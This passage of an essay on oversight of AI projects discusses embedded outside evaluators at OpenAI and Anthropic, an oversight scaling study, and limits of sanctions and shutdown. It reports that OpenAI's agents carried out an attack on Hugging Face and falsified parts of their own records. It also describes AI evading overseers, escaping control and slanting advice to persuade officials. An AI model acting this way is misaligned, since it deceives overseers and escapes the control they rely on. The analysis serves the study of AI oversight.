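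Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI invited them in for two days and later extended the visit to six. It shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the investigators found it forthcoming. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, excluded its response to the incident from the investigation, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

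Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The World Bank's Inspection Panel has a similar reason to consider how much criticism the Board will tolerate, but it does not need a new invitation for every case.

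In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to go further by accepting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and others soon signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators who control what they publish, have no other significant business with AI companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

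Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. That choice is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. This arrangement is much closer to the original promise.

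In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it can approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, but how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

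On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls this "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
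- **Apollo Research** will have six people there for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
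- **Goodfire**, an AI research lab, will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of the September pledge. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OLAF, by contrast, based its Frontex case largely on internal messages and notes.

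Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

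| | METR and Redwood's investigation | OpenAI's embedded assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | OpenAI, by invitation | OpenAI, by agreement with each group | Anthropic, by agreement |
| What information can it obtain? | Transcripts, agents' messages and answers from staff | Selected models, records and employees | "Employee-like access" |
| What can it impose? | Nothing beyond a public report | Nothing beyond public reports, with redactions | Nothing beyond public risk assessments |
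| How long does it take? | Six days on site; a report after about six weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Unspecified |
| Who can overrule or abolish it? | OpenAI controlled access and redactions | OpenAI controls access and redactions | Anthropic, since access is voluntary |

All three arrangements depend on the company's consent. A treaty could give the overseers of a joint AI project a right of entry like OLAF's, so oversight of AI need not have this weakness. But members would have to agree to such entry at the start, when the companies and governments with the most valuable secrets have the most bargaining power.

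### Understanding the evidence

Full access is of limited use to an overseer who cannot tell what the evidence means. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this problem with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. Suppose G is the overseer's rating at a particular oversight task and H is the rating of the AI trying to evade it. The overseer's chance of success is then:

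p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If the AI is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 800 points, it is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

These ratings measure skill at the task, and the two sides may differ less in that skill than in general ability. A genius cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw. Engels and colleagues assume that general ability makes no difference below some minimum, then raises skill at a steady rate, and stops helping above some maximum. If each point of general ability added only half a point of skill for both sides, a 400-point lead in general ability would become a 200-point lead at the task, and the overseer's chance would be about 24 percent.

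The researchers had AI models play four games against one another. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In the debate game, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. The other two games involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code and preventing an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. The researchers then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90 percent of the time give only a 73 percent chance of overall success.

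When the final AI was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded an estimated 9 to 14 percent of the time in three of the games. The estimate for debate was about 52 percent, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Wider gaps made success less likely.

The board of a joint AI project cannot use these figures to estimate its own odds of effective oversight. The researchers instructed models to deceive, and models that had learned deception in training might behave differently. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer, and another AI decided who had won the simulated crisis. The overseers were also AI models playing a game, without the months of work or the power to interview witnesses that an investigator would have.

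In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, mainly because the programs altered by more capable attackers worked more often. An organization's overseers might therefore do well at some tasks and badly at others, even against the same AI.

The Hugging Face investigation showed how hard this step already is. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also worked on ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7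 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

AI can also influence overseers through the information it gives them. An auditor can demand receipts, but delegates on a governing body rely on papers from the secretariat. An AI could soon tailor those papers to persuade each delegate.

### Acting in time

More than 18 months passed between OLAF's tip about Frontex and the resignation of the agency's director. One common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Estimates published in 2026, including one by the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggest that this horizon doubles about every four months.

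Eighteen months would allow four and a half doublings, or about a 23-fold increase. If the best model could handle an eight-hour task when OLAF received the letter, then by the time the director resigned its successor could handle a task of about 180 hours, more than a month's full-time work.

The investigators' findings would probably describe models that the organization had already replaced, and safeguards designed for those models might not work on their successors. The later AI would not necessarily be 23 times as dangerous or work 23 times as fast. A longer horizon does not measure whether a model obeys its owners, the trend may not last, and overseers' own tools would improve in the meantime.

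The Hugging Face attack happened much faster. The agents' main message board started on 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and activity had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. METR published the investigators' report six weeks later, on 26 August. That was quick, since an average OIOS investigation takes ten months or more, but an inquiry that starts after an attack cannot stop it. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

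A late finding can still help if the harm is reversible and sanctions can still affect the organization, but it may be useless if the organization gains decisive AI capability before the overseers finish investigating.

### Imposing a sanction

Most sanctions work by withholding something the organization needs. Member states can refuse to pay, staff can strike, and customers or partner organizations can go elsewhere. A joint AI project could become independent of all of them. It might fund itself through fees for the use of its models, as WIPO largely does through fees for processing international applications, and replace its staff with AI.

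OpenAI is still far from such independence. After the Medicare breach, Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise, promised to report future breaches immediately and said the company would support mandatory reporting. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that needs customers and investors has to take such pressure seriously. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the Australian hearing.

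By definition, outsiders could not force a project with decisive AI capability to do anything it was determined to resist. But the project might not resist. Its director might accept dismissal, and its members might disagree about whether to help a director who refused.

Whether member states could remove the head of an AI project could depend on whom the AI obeyed. When member states dismissed José Bustani from the OPCW in 2002, he lost his post at once because the organization's staff treated the vote as final. A similar vote might achieve nothing if the AI obeyed only the project's head. If the AI followed the treaty's procedure, the vote could take effect even over the resistance of the head's loyal supporters. But members would need to verify whom the AI would obey before a dispute began, which requires understanding a system that may be more capable than they are.

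### The case for human overseers

One good argument that human overseers could keep up is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Someone who cannot solve a difficult sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. In the code game, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest inspectors. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight tasks that give the overseer such an advantage.

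Human oversight works best when a question has a clear answer. Inspectors might be able to check whether a project had used more computing power than the treaty allowed, because large data centres consume measurable amounts of electricity. They would find it much harder to judge whether an AI's economic advice favoured one member, since the AI could bias its advice by leaving out options. Treaty negotiators could write more rules that are easy to check, but an organization that wanted to misbehave would have reason to focus on conduct that is hard to judge.

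Overseers can also use AI. The Hugging Face investigators could hardly have read all their transcripts without it, and the tools they complained about will probably improve. But an overseer has to decide which AI to trust. An independent but weaker model may miss what a stronger one hides. The project's best model would be more capable but might have the same hidden loyalties as the system under investigation.

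A partial answer is to use both and have people investigate any disagreements. The treaty would have to give the overseers their own computers, a copy of the project's best model and a budget that management could not cut. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of computing on an inquiry that mostly covered one week. Overseers with the UN Joint Inspection Unit's resources could not run such an inquiry continuously.

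A third argument is that overseers do not need to be fast if the project needs their approval before it acts. Under the board checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, a slow review would hold up the developers. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, so the board would have some warning.

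For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US government system for urgent intelligence. Critical messages had been taking nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and the system cut that to less than an hour in its first year.

Prior approval is probably the best answer to the problem of time, but it suits separate decisions, such as whether to begin a training run, better than an AI's continuous work inside the organization. OpenAI deliberately started the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a board might well have approved them because the agents were supposed to stay isolated. The board would also have to understand the safety evidence, and it would face pressure to approve if members believed a rival was catching up.

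AI runs on physical equipment that people control. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and kill switches or split model weights could give several governments a say in whether a model keeps running. An overseer does not have to be cleverer than the AI to use such controls, because a technician can disconnect a power supply without understanding the model that depends on it.

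But the people holding these controls must know when to use them and be willing to accept the consequences. If hospitals and banks relied on the project's AI, a government might hesitate to shut it down over an ambiguous report. A shutdown would also fail if the model was already running on computers elsewhere. Members could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a shutdown, tracking every copy of the weights, and holding regular drills while the project still needed their electricity and chips.
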